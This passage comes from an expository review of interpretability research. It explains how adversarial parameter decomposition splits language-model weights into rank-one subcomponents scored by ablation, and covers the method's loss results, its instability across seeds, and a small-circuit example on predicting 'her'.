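In parameter decomposition, researchers split the weights themselves and use ablation to decide where to split them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The sum looks like the one for singular directions, but the pieces don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A small remainder accounts for any difference between the sum and the original weights.

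A second neural network takes the model's internal activity as input and gives every subcomponent an importance score between 0 and 1 at each token. The score is the lowest strength to which the subcomponent may be reduced, where 1 is full strength and 0 is complete removal. During training, the researchers repeatedly choose strengths within these limits and penalise any difference between the weakened model's predictions and the original's. Some of the strengths are random, and others come from a search for the most harmful combination.

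Further penalties favour low scores and subcomponents that are important on few inputs. The method, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains the subcomponents and the scores together, so a score should stay high only where weakening the subcomponent would do damage.

Choosing many combinations matters because some errors appear only in certain ones. If two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to the same word's score, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once could classify both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the score by 3, so both must have high importance under VPD.

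The rule also detects redundancy that gradients and single ablations miss. If the two heads whose sum the next layer caps at 1 were subcomponents, at least one would need an importance above 0, because some combinations would otherwise remove both. The choice of which one might be arbitrary.

A subcomponent's importance depends on how removing it affects the output, not on the size of its gradient. Gradients still help train the subcomponents and find harmful combinations.

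### How well the decomposition works

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever noticeably important. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, had an importance above 0 at each token.

This table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in use. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

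| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping so few subcomponents raises the loss by only 0.23, which is a good result for such a sparse description. But the original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training, so the omitted subcomponents account for as much improvement as the other 88% of training.

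The number of subcomponents in use seems to depend more on the model than on the researchers' settings. When they varied the number available by a factor of eight, the number in use, by a slightly different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The individual subcomponents are less stable. The researchers repeated the decomposition with a different random seed and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training, so the decompositions agreed only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

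The most important weakness of the scores is that a determined search can find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that matter a great deal. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. The researchers argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a long enough search can exploit faint interference from circuits that are otherwise inactive. They think much more robustness is achievable, but do not know how much is necessary.

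They also list the model's small size as a limitation and say they have no principled way to measure how simple a subcomponent is.

Even so, several interventions provide evidence for the subcomponents tested. In the second layer, removing one query-matrix subcomponent, which had sizeable weights in several attention heads, greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others had very little effect on average attention. Xu's leading update directions were also spread across heads, but that alone is not a good reason to reject them, because a real mechanism may be spread out in the same way.

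### Six subcomponents or 150

Testing only whether a small part is sufficient can be misleading. In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. When they required only that the set work with everything else removed, six subcomponents were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895.

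The six subcomponents form two easily understood paths. One carries information about the princess's gender to the next word, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun. The same six also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". But when the researchers searched for a harmful way to restore some of the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

They then required the set to withstand such searches during selection. The resulting set had 150 subcomponents and kept the probability at 0.443 in the worst case the search found. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six subcomponents promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else.

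The same problem could affect the grafts of Panigrahi and colleagues and the rank-1 models of Cai and colleagues, since each test used only one fixed set of surrounding weights. A result better than the full model's, as with the six subcomponents, may be a sign that something is missing.

### What remains of the weak hypothesis

Of the methods in this section, L3D best supports the weak hypothesis, because it finds known circuits using only gradients. But it relies on how gradients differ between examples and on the few directions needed to describe each one. The share of energy in the leading directions of an average gradient measures neither. L3D also takes its gradients from a finished model with artificial reference outputs, and its clearest results come from toy networks.

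POLCA's random control suggests that, during training, tracking examples separately matters more than finding the leading directions, at least for carrying. VPD does not test the hypothesis, because it can succeed whether or not important subcomponents receive large gradients during training.

VPD could, however, give such a test an independent standard. Bushnaq and colleagues propose expressing training gradients in terms of the subcomponents, or decomposing the weight difference from fine-tuning, to learn what training is changing. Researchers could rank the subcomponents by their share of the gradient for each example, then check whether the highest-ranked ones have high importance scores more often than randomly chosen ones of the same size. They would need to repeat the decomposition with several seeds, because the subcomponents vary between runs. They would also need gradients from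 earlier in training or from reference outputs, because the ordinary gradients shrink towards zero on examples the model has already learned.
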